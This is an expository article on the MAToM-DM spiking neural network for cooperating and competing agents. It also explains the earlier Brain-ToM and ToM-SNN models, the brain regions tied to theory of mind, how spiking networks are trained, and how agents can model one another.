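# Zhuoya Zhao's theory-of-mind spiking neural network for cooperating and competing agents

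## Theory of mind, spiking neurons and agents that learn together

MAToM-DM (multi-agent theory-of-mind decision-making) is a computer model in which several artificial agents learn to cooperate or compete, each predicting what the others will do before choosing its own action. Zhuoya Zhao, Feifei Zhao, Yuxuan Zhao, Yi Zeng and Yinqian Sun introduced it in *A brain-inspired theory of mind spiking neural network improves multi-agent cooperation*, published in *Patterns* in June 2023 (volume 4, issue 8). All five worked at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing.

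Zhao and colleagues think the usual methods for training groups of agents perform less well because they mostly choose actions from what each agent observes, with nothing that resembles human insight into other people. Their central claim is that agents that also predict one another cooperate and compete more efficiently, and earn more reward, than agents that act on their observations alone. In their model, MAToM-DM, a spiking neural network called MAToM-SNN makes these predictions. Its Self-MAToM module uses the agent's own experience, and its Other-MAToM module uses past observations of the other agents. A separate decision-making module then chooses the action.

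### Predicting an action and attributing a belief

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend, and so to predict what they will do. Psychologists often test for it with a false-belief task, the best known being the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who has watched all this then has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the marble is there, even though the child knows it is in the box.

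The test depends on a situation in which belief and fact differ. Most of the time they agree, and then someone may predict an action correctly without using theory of mind. If Sally has gone to the basket on each of the last ten days, anyone who has kept count can predict, without considering her beliefs, that she will go there tomorrow. So a correct prediction of an action is only weak evidence that the predictor has attributed a belief.

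In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured this gap in language models. Their models played repeated hide-and-seek, with two possible actions per round, against programmed opponents whose beliefs the researchers could read directly from the simulator. Fine-tuning on good moves raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, from −13.5 to +2.3 per 50-round match when it played the seeker against one such opponent. A second version, which also learned to write out its strategy, also improved. But when the researchers asked it what the opponent believed, its answers had a mean squared error of 0.016, worse than the 0.011 from a constant guess. The belief test used only six recorded histories, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but learning to play better clearly did not make the model good at reporting its opponent's beliefs.

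MAToM-DM's modules predict other agents' behaviour, and the agents adjust to those predictions. Higher reward would be evidence that the predictions are useful, but it would not be enough to show that the network represents what another agent believes.

### How a spiking neuron works

A unit in an ordinary neural network takes in numbers and puts out a number. A unit in a spiking neural network accumulates input over time and sends a brief pulse, a spike, when it reaches a threshold. *MAToM*, the code repository for the 2023 article, requires BrainCog, a software platform from the same group. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *BrainCog*, list several neuron models that the platform offers, among them the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

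τ dV/dt = −V + I

Here V is the membrane potential, roughly the charge that the neuron has built up, I is the incoming current, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly V responds. A computer has to advance this equation in steps. If each step lasts half of τ, the equation becomes

V(t+1) = V(t) + 0.5 (I − V(t))

which moves V half of the remaining way towards I. Take a threshold of 1 and let V start at 0. With a steady input of 1.5, V goes to 0.75 and then to 1.125, which is over the threshold, so the neuron fires on the second step. In a common version of the model V then drops back to 0 and the cycle starts again, giving one spike every two steps. With an input of 0.8, V climbs through 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 towards 0.8 and never gets to 1. The neuron stays silent however long the input lasts.

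The neuron stays silent because of the leak, the −V in the equation, which drains weak input away as fast as it arrives. Without the leak, an input of 0.8 would add 0.4 at every step and the neuron would fire on the third. Stronger input makes the neuron fire more often. An input of 1.1 takes four steps to produce a spike, while an input of 1.5 takes two.

### Why researchers use spiking networks

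Spiking neurons are attractive partly because they resemble biological ones. Zeng and colleagues want to model particular brain areas and connect the models, and neurons that communicate by timed pulses suit this better than units that exchange decimal numbers.

The other attraction of spiking networks is lower energy use, though this advantage is less settled than the literature sometimes suggests. A spike is either present or absent, so a receiving neuron only has to add the connection's weight when one arrives, whereas an ordinary network multiplies and then adds. The energy model in *STEP* (2025), a benchmark of spiking transformers, assigns 0.9 picojoules to an addition and 4.6 to a multiplication followed by an addition. But it also assigns 3.12 picojoules to fetching one bit from a 16-megabyte cache. When memory access was included, the spiking transformer used more energy overall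 than a conventional one running on low-precision numbers. According to *Sustainable AI* (2025), memory and communication also use more energy than arithmetic on specialised hardware.

Neuromorphic chips, which implement spiking neurons physically and usually keep memory next to the processing circuits, are meant to reduce that energy use. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) cites gains of up to 101 times over conventional networks, but notes that measurements on ordinary hardware will hardly reflect them. BrainCog runs on PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library, so the published code simulates its spikes in software. The energy argument for MAToM-DM is therefore about possible future savings on other hardware. The group's November 2023 paper on a different model, *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation* (Zhao, Zhao and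 colleagues), likewise describes the potential of spiking networks for future multi-robot applications.

### Two ways of training them

Training a network means adjusting the weights of its connections. Ordinary networks do this by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the final error, then shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the error. This calculation fails with spikes. If a small increase in one weight raises a neuron's V from 0.95 to 0.96, the neuron still does not fire, so the output and the error stay the same. The slope used in backpropagation is therefore zero on both sides of the threshold, and it is undefined at the threshold itself, where the output jumps.

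Surrogate gradients get round this problem, as *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) explains in detail. The network keeps its all-or-nothing spikes when it runs, but when the algorithm works backwards through the network, it replaces their true slope with the slope of a smooth curve. *Direct Training High-Performance Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), a review of such methods, includes the arctangent among these curves. One version of its slope is 1/(1 + π²(V − 1)²), which is about 0.98 when V is 0.95 and 0.22 when V is 0.4, so neurons that nearly fired receive most of the correction. The method works well in practice, though its theory came later. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) compares it with methods that have a firmer theoretical basis to explain its success.

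Reward-modulated spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or R-STDP, needs no slopes. It builds on a rule from neuroscience in which a connection grows stronger when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires shortly after. The closer together the two spikes are, the larger the change. R-STDP holds this change in a decaying store, called the eligibility trace, until a reward arrives. It then multiplies what is left by the reward and applies the result to the connection. For example, if a pair of spikes leaves a trace of 0.10 that shrinks by 10% at each step, a reward of 1 five steps later strengthens the connection by about 0.06. A penalty of −1 at that point would weaken it by the same amount.

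R-STDP uses only the activity of the two neurons and one shared reward signal, which makes it the more plausible account of what brains do. However, Zeng and colleagues observe that neurons following the underlying timing rule organise themselves poorly because they lack global information. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their timing-rule network reached 97.9% accuracy and their backpropagation network 99.58%, although the timing-rule network had the harder task because it learned without labels. The group has used both methods in its theory-of-mind work. The model in *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022), whose agents help others avoid dangers in a simple grid world, learned by R-STDP. The spiking decision network in the November 2023 paper learned by surrogate gradients.

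### Several learners in one environment

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a numerical score of how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations, usually by assigning a probability to each possible action. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward over time, with later rewards commonly counting somewhat less. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment, and each agent's results depend on what the others do. The agents may share one reward, as in a team game, or have opposing rewards.

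Learning together is hard because each agent is part of the others' environment. For example, two agents might each choose between a left and a right target, with both earning 1 if they choose different targets and 0 if they collide. Early in training, the second agent goes left 90% of the time, so the first earns 0.9 on average by going right and 0.1 by going left. It learns to go right. But the second agent is learning too, and later goes left only 20% of the time. The first agent now earns an average of 0.2 by going right and would earn 0.8 by going left, so the choice it learned is now the worse one, even though the rules of the game haven't changed.

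The same thing in symbols: let s be the current state, s′ the next one, a₁ and a₂ the two agents' actions and π₂ the second agent's policy. From the first agent's side, the chance of reaching s′ is

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂ | s)

where the sum runs over everything the second agent might do. The environment's own rule, P, stays fixed. But π₂ changes whenever the second agent learns, and P₁ changes with it. The November 2023 paper by Zhao and colleagues gives this moving transition rule as a reason for agents to infer things about one another.

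Prediction helps because it supplies the missing variable, the other agent's action. If the first agent can foresee that the second will go left, then going right earns 1, and this stays true throughout training. But the instability moves into the predictor, which must keep up with a partner that is still changing. A predictor helps only if it is more accurate than always assuming the partner's most common action. In the example, an agent that always trusts its forecasts earns an average reward equal to their accuracy. If the partner goes left 90% of the time, forecasts that are right 85% of the time earn 0.85 on average, while always going right earns 0.9.

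### From ToMnet to language-model agents

The best-known earlier attempt to model other agents with a neural network is DeepMind's ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). ToMnet combined three networks. One summarised an agent's past episodes, another summarised its current episode, and the third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do. In a grid-world version of the Sally-Anne test, objects sometimes changed places outside an agent's field of view, and ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would act as if nothing had moved. To get explicit statements about beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train ToMnet on the agents' own reports of where they believed the objects were, and the researchers doubted that such data would be as readily available in the real world. ToMnet only observed other agents and had no actions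 of its own to improve, whereas MAToM-DM uses its predictions when choosing actions.

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) also applied theory of mind to reinforcement learning, for agents working with partners they have never met. They grouped training partners by habit and trained a specialist policy for each group. During play, recurrent networks estimate a new partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked, and the agent switches to the policy for the group that fits best. When the agent could see the whole kitchen, this method matched or beat a single all-purpose policy in six of seven layouts. Replacing the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions lowered the average score only slightly, so much of the benefit may come from recognising patterns of behaviour.

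Other researchers now start from language models. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to produce ten vectors (lists of numbers inside the model) that match a compressed version of its partner's reasoning. The agent generates these vectors before it reasons and acts, without access to the partner's reasoning. Its average Overcooked score rose from 94.7 to 106.7, about half of the way to the 117.7 it reached when the researchers gave it the partner's actual next action and intent. Prompting the model to think about its partner raised the score only to 96.4.

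Even much stronger models are better at using a belief than inferring one. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best available action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7%. Asking it to work out and write down those beliefs did not reliably improve its forecasts.

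## The brain regions behind the design

Brain-imaging studies consistently find that the same few regions become more active when people think about what somebody else believes or wants. In a book chapter on this research, Koster-Hale and Saxe call this group of regions "astonishingly robust and reliable". Most higher-level thinking produces activity patterns that vary far more between people and tasks. The two regions that appear most often are the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), above and behind the ear where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC), behind the forehead on the inner faces of the two frontal lobes.

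Neuroscientists link the TPJ to distinguishing one's own perspective from another person's and to tracking what that person believes. They link the mPFC to representing one's own and other people's beliefs and traits. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) follows a common subdivision in which the lower mPFC deals with oneself and the upper mPFC with others.

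Two more regions have supporting roles. The inferior frontal gyrus (IFG), on the outer side of the frontal lobe, suppresses one's own perspective when it conflicts with someone else's. Some of the evidence comes from a patient Zeng and colleagues discuss, who had damage to the IFG and the area next to it. The patient did well on a false-belief task that gave no clue to the object's real location, but failed when knowing the location interfered.

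The role of the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), on the inner surface of the brain behind the mPFC, is harder to define. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks*, cite research in which the ACC evaluates another person's situation. Zeng and colleagues cite work connecting it with beliefs that no longer match reality.

### Cooperation and deception in the scanner

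Lissek, Peters and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperation and Deception Recruit Different Subsets of the Theory-of-Mind Network*, looked for differences between friendly and hostile interactions. They scanned 13 healthy adults while they viewed six four-picture cartoon stories. Two stories showed cooperation, two showed one character deceiving another, and two showed two characters cooperating to deceive a third. After 15 seconds, the participants had to think about what one character intended and what another expected. For comparison, they also saw the pictures in jumbled order, with questions about, for example, the colour of the background.

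Cooperation and deception both activated the TPJ on both sides of the brain, as well as the precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex, two neighbouring areas towards the back of the brain. Deception also activated parts of the mPFC, the ACC and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. Lissek and colleagues think these frontal regions deal with the mismatch between what the deceiver intends and what the victim expects.

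This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is rather thin. There were only two stories of each kind, so a peculiarity of one cartoon could have affected the result, and the statistical threshold was lenient (p < 0.02, with no correction for the many comparisons in a brain scan). The deception stories were also unfair, and some of the extra activity may have been a reaction to the unfairness. The participants only watched the cartoons, but Lissek and colleagues mention two studies in which people played games of trust themselves, and the mPFC was active when players judged whether someone meant to cooperate. Players in a cooperative game may therefore need the mPFC as much as players in a competitive one.

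A scan also cannot show whether a region is necessary for a task. In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) used a game to test whether people need the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC) to reason about an opponent. An employee earns money by working when the employer inspects or by shirking when the employer does not, so the employee benefits from anticipating how their own choices will change the employer's expectations. Over 150 rounds against a computer opponent, 33 people with mPFC damage earned as much as 73 healthy people and 16 people with damage elsewhere. According to a model fitted to their choices, they also did as much strategic reasoning about the opponent. The only difference was that they were slower, apparently because they wanted more evidence before deciding.

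### Brain-ToM and the blindfold

In 2020 Zeng and colleagues built the imaging findings into Brain-ToM, a spiking network for a humanoid robot, and gave it a version of the Sally-Anne test. A participant robot watches while a toy ladybird goes into a yellow box. The experimenters then hold a blindfold in front of a second robot, the actor, and move the ladybird to a green box. The participant has to point to where the actor thinks the ladybird is.

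The right answer depends on whether the blindfold can be seen through. One group of robots had learned from their own experience that it was opaque, while another had used an identical-looking transparent one.

Two small networks did the learning. The first, standing for the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex, learned in 160 trials when a blindfold or a turned head stops the robot from seeing an object. The second, standing for the ACC, learned in 50 trials that an object out of sight is still where the robot last saw it. In the test, a robot that knew the blindfold to be opaque went through these steps:

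1. The TPJ part held two descriptions of the move: the participant's own, without a blindfold, and the actor's, with one.
2. The conflict between them activated the IFG part, which suppressed the participant's own description so that the actor's went first.
3. The precuneus network applied the participant's experience of the blindfold to the actor and concluded that the actor had not seen the move.
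4. The ACC network therefore left the ladybird in the yellow box, and the upper mPFC stored this as the actor's belief.
5. The participant's own description then took the same route, and the lower mPFC stored the belief that the ladybird was in the green box.
6. The two beliefs conflicted, so the IFG acted again and suppressed the participant's own. The robot pointed to the yellow box.

The robot passed all 20 repetitions. Robots that had learned with the transparent blindfold pointed to the green box, although they saw the same scene in the test. This difference is good evidence that the model used its own experience to work out what the actor could see. When Zeng and colleagues instead left the blindfold on the desk, the robots correctly concluded that the actor had seen the move.

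Zeng and colleagues then cut the connections of the IFG. Without its link to the TPJ, the robot misjudged what the actor had seen. Without its link to the mPFC, the robot worked out the actor's belief correctly but then pointed to the ladybird's real location, much as the patient with frontal damage had trouble setting aside what was true. The researchers had built both rounds of suppression into the model, and learning changed only the precuneus and ACC networks. The cuts therefore show that the model needs its IFG part, but they do not show that the brain solves the problem in the same way.

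The same is true of reaction times. The TPJ, IFG and mPFC parts together took 87.7 milliseconds of simulated time to reason about a false belief, 69.8 for a true one and about 15 for the robot's own belief. Zeng and colleagues note that this order agrees with human imaging studies, but a false belief was bound to take longest in this model because its signals pass through the IFG twice.

### ToM-SNN and the rescue test

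Brain-ToM treats everyone else as a copy of itself with a different view. ToM-SNN, the 2022 model that Zhao and colleagues also presented in *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others*, allows for agents with different habits. It has four modules, which work in sequence:

- The perspective-taking module, based on the TPJ and the IFG, estimates what the other agent can see. In BrainCog, Zeng and colleagues describe such a module as using two grids of ones and zeros, one for the cells visible from a given position and one for the cells that contain objects.
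- The policy inference module, based on the lower mPFC, classifies the other agent's style of behaviour from its recent movements.
- The action prediction module, based on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on the outer side of the frontal lobe, combines the estimated view with the style to forecast the next move.
- The state evaluation module, based on the ACC, judges whether that move would be safe.

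If it would not be safe, the agent follows a fixed rule and stops the other from moving.

Training took 300 episodes. The connections between the IFG and the TPJ stayed fixed, as in Brain-ToM, and the state evaluation module learned from spike timing alone. The other two modules learned by R-STDP, with rewards based on the accuracy of their predictions. The reward was +1 for correctly predicting an action and −1 for a wrong prediction. An agent could determine this reward itself by observing what the other agent did. But the policy module's reward also depended on the other agent's true style, which the researchers had to supply.

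The test took place on a 7-by-7 grid, where a bystander equipped with ToM-SNN and two pedestrians each headed for their own goal. Walls blocked parts of their views. Zhao and colleagues gave the second pedestrian one of three styles. A reckless pedestrian acted only to reach its goal, an experienced one had learned to avoid agents it could see, and a cautious one also kept away from walls. When a wall hid another agent from an experienced pedestrian, the pedestrian stepped towards a cell it falsely believed was free. The bystander could see the danger, work out that the pedestrian could not, and stop the pedestrian.

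Zhao and colleagues ran 100 random layouts for each pedestrian style. With ToM-SNN, collisions clearly fell for reckless and experienced pedestrians and hardly changed for cautious ones, who rarely collided anyway. The paper shows this result only in histograms. Its numerical scores are for the bystander, who started each episode with 50 points and lost 3 per time step, 40 for a collision and 10 for helping.

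| Second pedestrian | Bystander with ToM-SNN | Bystander with Brain-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 35.93 ± 3.83 | 36.00 ± 3.74 |
| Experienced | 37.28 ± 2.42 | 36.18 ± 3.77 |
| Cautious | 37.76 ± 0.82 | 36.26 ± 3.58 |

These scores mostly reflect the bystander's penalties for helping. With cautious pedestrians, ToM-SNN scored 1.5 points higher. If travel times and collisions were the same for both models, it stepped in about 15 fewer times per 100 episodes. With reckless pedestrians, the two models did equally well. The main benefit of recognising styles therefore seems to be that the bystander stepped in less often for agents who could look after themselves.

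It is less clear how much the rescues depended on inferring false beliefs. A reckless pedestrian walks into others even in plain view, so the bystander can save it by predicting its path. The bystander needs to infer a false belief only when the pedestrian is behind a wall, and the scores are not broken down to show those episodes separately. Zhao and colleagues compared ToM-SNN with Brain-ToM and with no model, but removing only the perspective-taking module would have been more informative.

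### What changed from model to model

Between 2020 and 2022 the group kept the TPJ and the IFG in much the same roles, but gave the other regions new roles or left them without a module.

| Region | Job in Brain-ToM | Job in ToM-SNN |
|---|---|---|
| TPJ | Separates own view from the other's | Estimates the other's view |
| IFG | Suppresses own view, then own belief | Suppresses own view |
| Precuneus and posterior cingulate | Learns what blocks sight | No module |
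| ACC | Learns that hidden objects stay put | Judges the other's safety |
| Lower mPFC | Stores own belief | Infers the other's style |
| Upper mPFC | Stores the other's belief | No module |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | No module | Predicts the other's action |

Neither the article's abstract nor the readme of *MAToM* contains such a list of regions for the 2023 model, MAToM-DM. Zhao's team describes Self-MAToM and Other-MAToM as brain-inspired, but the table can't be used to tell which regions they stand for.

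MAToM-DM's connection to the earlier models is clearer in what the models do. ToM-SNN combined self-experience and knowledge of others in one chain of modules, whereas MAToM-DM has a separate module for each. Its agents adjust their own behaviour to the predictions instead of following a fixed rescue rule. The 2023 abstract mentions no false-belief test, so MAToM-DM seems to have moved away from the kind of task that most directly connected the earlier models with psychology.

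### Division of labour and circuitry

"Brain-inspired" can mean that engineers have borrowed the brain's division of labour. Brain research suggests that taking another's perspective, suppressing one's own and predicting an action are separate functions, and the engineers build a module for each. The 2020 and 2022 models are clearly brain-inspired in this sense. Zhao and colleagues add that people can interpret each module's output, and that a new feature in the task requires retraining only the module concerned. These practical benefits don't depend on giving the modules anatomical names.

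There is only weak evidence for the much stronger claim that a network works like the circuitry of the region it stands for. The ACC part learned about hidden objects in one model and judged safety in the next. A simulation of the real ACC should be able to do both, since the same tissue performs all of the region's functions. The networks are also tiny. The two that learned in Brain-ToM had three hidden neurons each, and the policy inference module of ToM-SNN connects 14 input neurons to 18 output neurons.

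In *On computational models of theory of mind and the imitative reinforcement learning*, Gorgan Mohammadi and Ganjtabesh (2024) instead based their spiking model on the mirror neuron system, whose cells respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, cites brain-stimulation evidence that mirror-neuron areas help to distinguish types of grip but not to interpret an action's purpose, and concludes that neuroscience cannot yet strongly inform the design of such systems. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the specific roles of the regions were unclear, and Zhao and colleagues wrote that ToM-SNN was meant to reduce risks rather than to reveal a biological mechanism.

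To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to compare a model's internal activity with a brain's. A team in Boston has collected some suitable data. In patients undergoing neurosurgery, the team recorded single neurons that represent other people's beliefs, as the *Harvard Gazette* reported in *Single neurons linked to social reasoning identified for first time* (2021). According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the cells had encoded the scenario correctly 72% of the time when the patient answered a question correctly, and 56% of the time when the answer was wrong. The artificial neurons in a faithful model should show a similar drop in accuracy before the model makes a mistake.

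Another test is to compare damage to the model with damage to the brain. Switching off the policy inference module in ToM-SNN would deprive the action predictor of information about the other agent's style, so its predictions should get worse. The patients Hsieh and colleagues tested, however, reasoned about their opponent as well as anyone else, though they were slower. The learning rule needs separate evidence, because neuroscientists do not yet know which kinds of change in the connections between neurons allow a brain to tell individuals apart, as *How artificial agents can help us understand social recognition*, an essay in The Transmitter, points out. To support the proposed wiring, a model that uses it would have to match such data better than an equally large network with different wiring.

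## How an agent predicts what the others will do

For each decision in MAToM-DM, the agent receives an observation and MAToM-SNN predicts the other agents' actions. The decision-making module uses both the observation and the prediction to choose the agent's action. After all the agents have acted, the agent can compare its prediction with what the others did.

In a simple example that is not one of the article's experiments, two agents are on a line, A at 3 and B at 1, with targets at 2 and 5. Each agent picks a target and goes to it. The team then loses one point for every unit of distance between each target and its nearest agent.

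| What happens | A ends at | B ends at | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to the nearer target | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| A correctly predicts that B will go to 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| A wrongly predicts that B will go to 2 | 5 | 5 | −3 |

A wrong prediction lowers the score here as much as no prediction, but A does not need to be certain. If A thinks B will go to 2 with probability p, going to 5 scores −3(1 − p) on average and going to 2 scores −3p, so target 5 is the better choice whenever p is above one half. With p = 0.7, the averages are −0.9 for target 5 and −2.1 for target 2.

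The two agents can easily collide at 5 if B also makes predictions and assumes, as A does, that its partner will take the nearer target. B then expects A at 2, heads for 5 and meets A there. They collide because each agent assumes the other does not predict. Agents that train together can avoid this, because collisions reduce their reward and one of them may learn to give way. But then a predictor also has to learn which of them gives way.

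### Inputs, outputs and training signals

Self-MAToM stores the agent's own experience in a buffer and trains a spiking network on it. To predict what another agent will do, it gives this network an observation of that agent. Other-MAToM learns directly from its record of the other agents.

To go from reasoning about itself to reasoning about another agent, an agent has to change its viewpoint, as the perspective-taking module that Zeng and colleagues describe in BrainCog does. A would have to work out how the line looks from position 1, with one target, a partner and the other target one, two and four units to the right, respectively.

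The decision-making module learns from reward through reinforcement learning. A predictor needs a different training signal, most obviously the actions the other agents actually took. Systems of this kind often use cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the predictor gave to the action that occurred. The loss is 0.22 if that probability was 0.8 and 2.30 if it was 0.1, so confident mistakes cause the largest corrections.

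Neither the article's abstract nor the *MAToM* readme specifies MAToM-SNN's loss or whether the network learns by surrogate gradients or by R-STDP. The script that runs the model is named "main_rnn_spiking.py", which suggests a recurrent spiking network, one that carries information over from earlier steps. However, a file name is weak evidence, and this one doesn't show which module is recurrent.

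The overall arrangement is common. According to *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), most recent work on modelling other agents uses a dedicated module with its own training objective, and the module's output helps the agent choose its actions.

An agent that correctly predicts another agent's next action may still learn little about where the other is going. If the agents on the line moved one unit at a time, A could be sure that B's next move would be to the right, but A still wouldn't know which target B was heading for, because both targets are to the right of B.

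### Using oneself as the model

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested an idea close to Self-MAToM. In their method, Self Other-Modeling, an agent's policy network takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal. The agent improves its guess as follows:

1. It runs the same network with the two players' places and goals swapped. The output is what the agent itself would do if it were the other player and had the guessed goal.
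2. It compares this output with the action the other player really took.
3. It adjusts the guess, but not the network's weights, to make that action more likely. In most of the experiments it did this ten times per step.
4. It chooses its next action using the improved guess.

The weights change only at the end of an episode, in response to reward. The swap puts the agent's true goal where the other player's guess should go, so the method assumes that the other player has guessed correctly.

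Raileanu and colleagues compared self-modelling with a separate network trained on the other player's actions, which is roughly the idea behind Other-MAToM. In one game, two agents collected coins of three colours on an 8-by-8 grid. Each agent had a secret colour. Coins in either agent's colour raised their shared reward, while coins in the third colour lowered it. The separate network correctly predicted which of five actions the partner would take next about half the time, but its agents collected the partner's colour no more often than the harmful one. The self-modelling agents learned to prefer the partner's colour and earned more.

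This result shows that fairly accurate action predictions can be useless to the agent that receives them. It is less convincing as evidence that self-based prediction works better than record-based prediction. The self-modelling agents had a place in their network for the partner's goal and only had to choose among three colours, whereas the separate network had to learn that goals mattered. Some of the self-modelling agents' advantage probably came from that built-in knowledge.

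In another game, the agents had different roles. One had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walked through to its goal. The self-modelling agents still did best on average, but by a smaller margin. An agent can use its own policy to understand the partner at the switch only after it has learned to work the switch itself.

Self-MAToM trains a network on stored experience instead of adjusting a guess about a goal, but it makes the same assumption, that the other agent would act as the agent itself would. Its predictions should therefore be good when the two agents have similar goals and abilities, even if they have never met. The predictions may also stay accurate while the other agent is still learning, because if two similar agents improve at the same rate, each one's recent experience remains a fair guide to the other, provided the buffer does not hold too much from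 earlier, less skilled play.

The method can fail badly when the partner is a different kind of agent. Suppose B runs on a battery and the only charger is at 5. A has never needed a charger, so it imagines itself at 1 and predicts that B will go to 2. A makes this mistake every time, and more of its own experience doesn't help, because none of it involves running out of power. In their November 2023 paper, Zhao and colleagues write that a brain can use its model of itself to infer someone else's beliefs if the two have sufficiently similar models.

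### Learning from the other's record

Other-MAToM should handle the battery well. After B has gone to 5 a few times, the record contains the habit, and the predictor can use it without information about its cause. A familiar partner with unusual goals or abilities is therefore the best case for Other-MAToM.

An unfamiliar agent is harder to predict because the predictor has no record of its behaviour. How much harder depends on which agents the predictor has met before. Ni and colleagues point out that networks such as ToMnet learn from many agents which patterns of behaviour are likely, and can then improve their predictions of a new agent after watching it for a few steps. For example, an agent that has met ten battery-powered robots may need to see the eleventh turn towards the charger only once to predict what it will do next. But if all the earlier agents had the same habits, the network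 has no basis for predicting different ones.

A's record of a familiar partner can also have gaps. If B has started every round at 1, A has no direct evidence of what B would do from 6. A may then predict B better from its own experience of starting at 6, as long as B resembles A in the ways that affect B's behavior.

Record-based prediction can also require many networks in large groups. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier methods use a separate network for each agent they observe. If every agent keeps one for every other agent, 4 agents need 12 networks and 10 need 90. The group's later model, ToCM, avoids this by using a single network for all agents. A self-based predictor avoids it too, because an agent can use its own policy to put itself in the place of any number of others, which Raileanu and colleagues mention as an advantage.

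### How self-experience might speed up learning about others

Zhao and colleagues also found that Self-MAToM helps Other-MAToM learn faster. Neither the abstract nor the readme includes measurements, so it is unclear how large this effect is or how many partners it holds for.

The finding is plausible because an agent knows exactly what it saw and wanted when it acted, but has to estimate both for anyone else. If agent B behaves like agent A from every starting point except one, a predictor that starts with A's habits only has to correct that one case, while a predictor that starts with nothing has to learn B's behaviour from each starting point separately. By the same reasoning, starting with A's habits should help less, and could even hurt, when B is very different from A, because the predictor has to unlearn those habits first.

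*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024) provides some related evidence from a non-spiking deep network. An actor searched an 11-by-11 grid for a target, which it could see only within the 5-by-5 area around itself. Three distractors looked identical to the target. A network took up to five of the actor's past steps as input and predicted the position the actor was trying to reach, its next action and its next position.

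Bianco and colleagues trained one version of the network to also predict the actor's beliefs about the target's location. Nobody can observe another agent's beliefs directly, so the training used the system's own beliefs as the correct answers. The system recorded these beliefs while it did the task and learned to connect them with its own movements. The researchers call this the "like-them" assumption.

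Learning about beliefs helped most when the actor could not see the target. With 15 training maps, which provided 450 runs, accuracy in those cases rose from 51.11% to 58.17%. Guessing among the four objects would give 25%. Across all cases, the largest gain was from 67.57% to 69.45%, with 25 maps, and the gain was statistically significant only with more than 20 maps. The gain shrank when the network had plenty of examples.

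These results support the general idea that an agent can learn something useful about others by observing itself, especially when examples are scarce. They don't test the finding about MAToM-DM, because both of Bianco's networks could learn from the system's own behaviour and differed in whether they also learned to predict beliefs. To test that finding, researchers would have to train Other-MAToM with and without Self-MAToM's help on the same observations, and compare their accuracy at several points in training. They would also need to repeat the comparison with dissimilar partners.

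In the main experiments, the actors in the test used the same planning method as those in the training data, so "self" and "other" were very similar. Bianco and colleagues later reduced the number of samples that the actor's planner could use from 250 to as few as 5. This made the actor's choices worse, and the network's predictions became less accurate. Slower actors were also harder to predict, but faster ones were not. The researchers conclude that similarity is not a strict requirement, which seems fair, since the network still predicted these actors reasonably well. However, most of the differences they tried were of degree, and an actor with the same goal and a weaker planner is much more like the observer than one with a different goal.

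### Opponents that adapt

In a team, a correct prediction tends to stay correct. If A expects B to go to 2 and goes to 5 itself, B gets the best possible score by going to 2, so B has good reason to keep going there.

Suppose instead that B is chasing A and gains whatever A loses. A still scores 0 if they end at different targets and −3 if they end at the same one. A learns that B goes to 2, so A moves to 5. B then does better by going to 5 as well. A's prediction was right when A learned it, but acting on it gives B a reason to switch targets, which would make the prediction wrong.

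A record-based predictor is slow to adjust to such a change. Suppose A expects B to choose whichever target B chose more often in the last ten rounds, and keeps its old prediction when there is a tie. B chooses target 2 ten times in a row and then switches to target 5. A is wrong for the next six rounds and loses 18 points before its prediction changes. B can then switch back. With a shorter memory, A would recover sooner, but B could also mislead it with fewer moves.

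Putting itself in B's place doesn't solve A's problem either. If A were B and expected its opponent to go to 5, it would go to 5, so A should go to 2. But B can follow the same reasoning and go to 2, and so on without end. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random with equal probability. A then scores −1.5 on average, and no predictor can improve on that.

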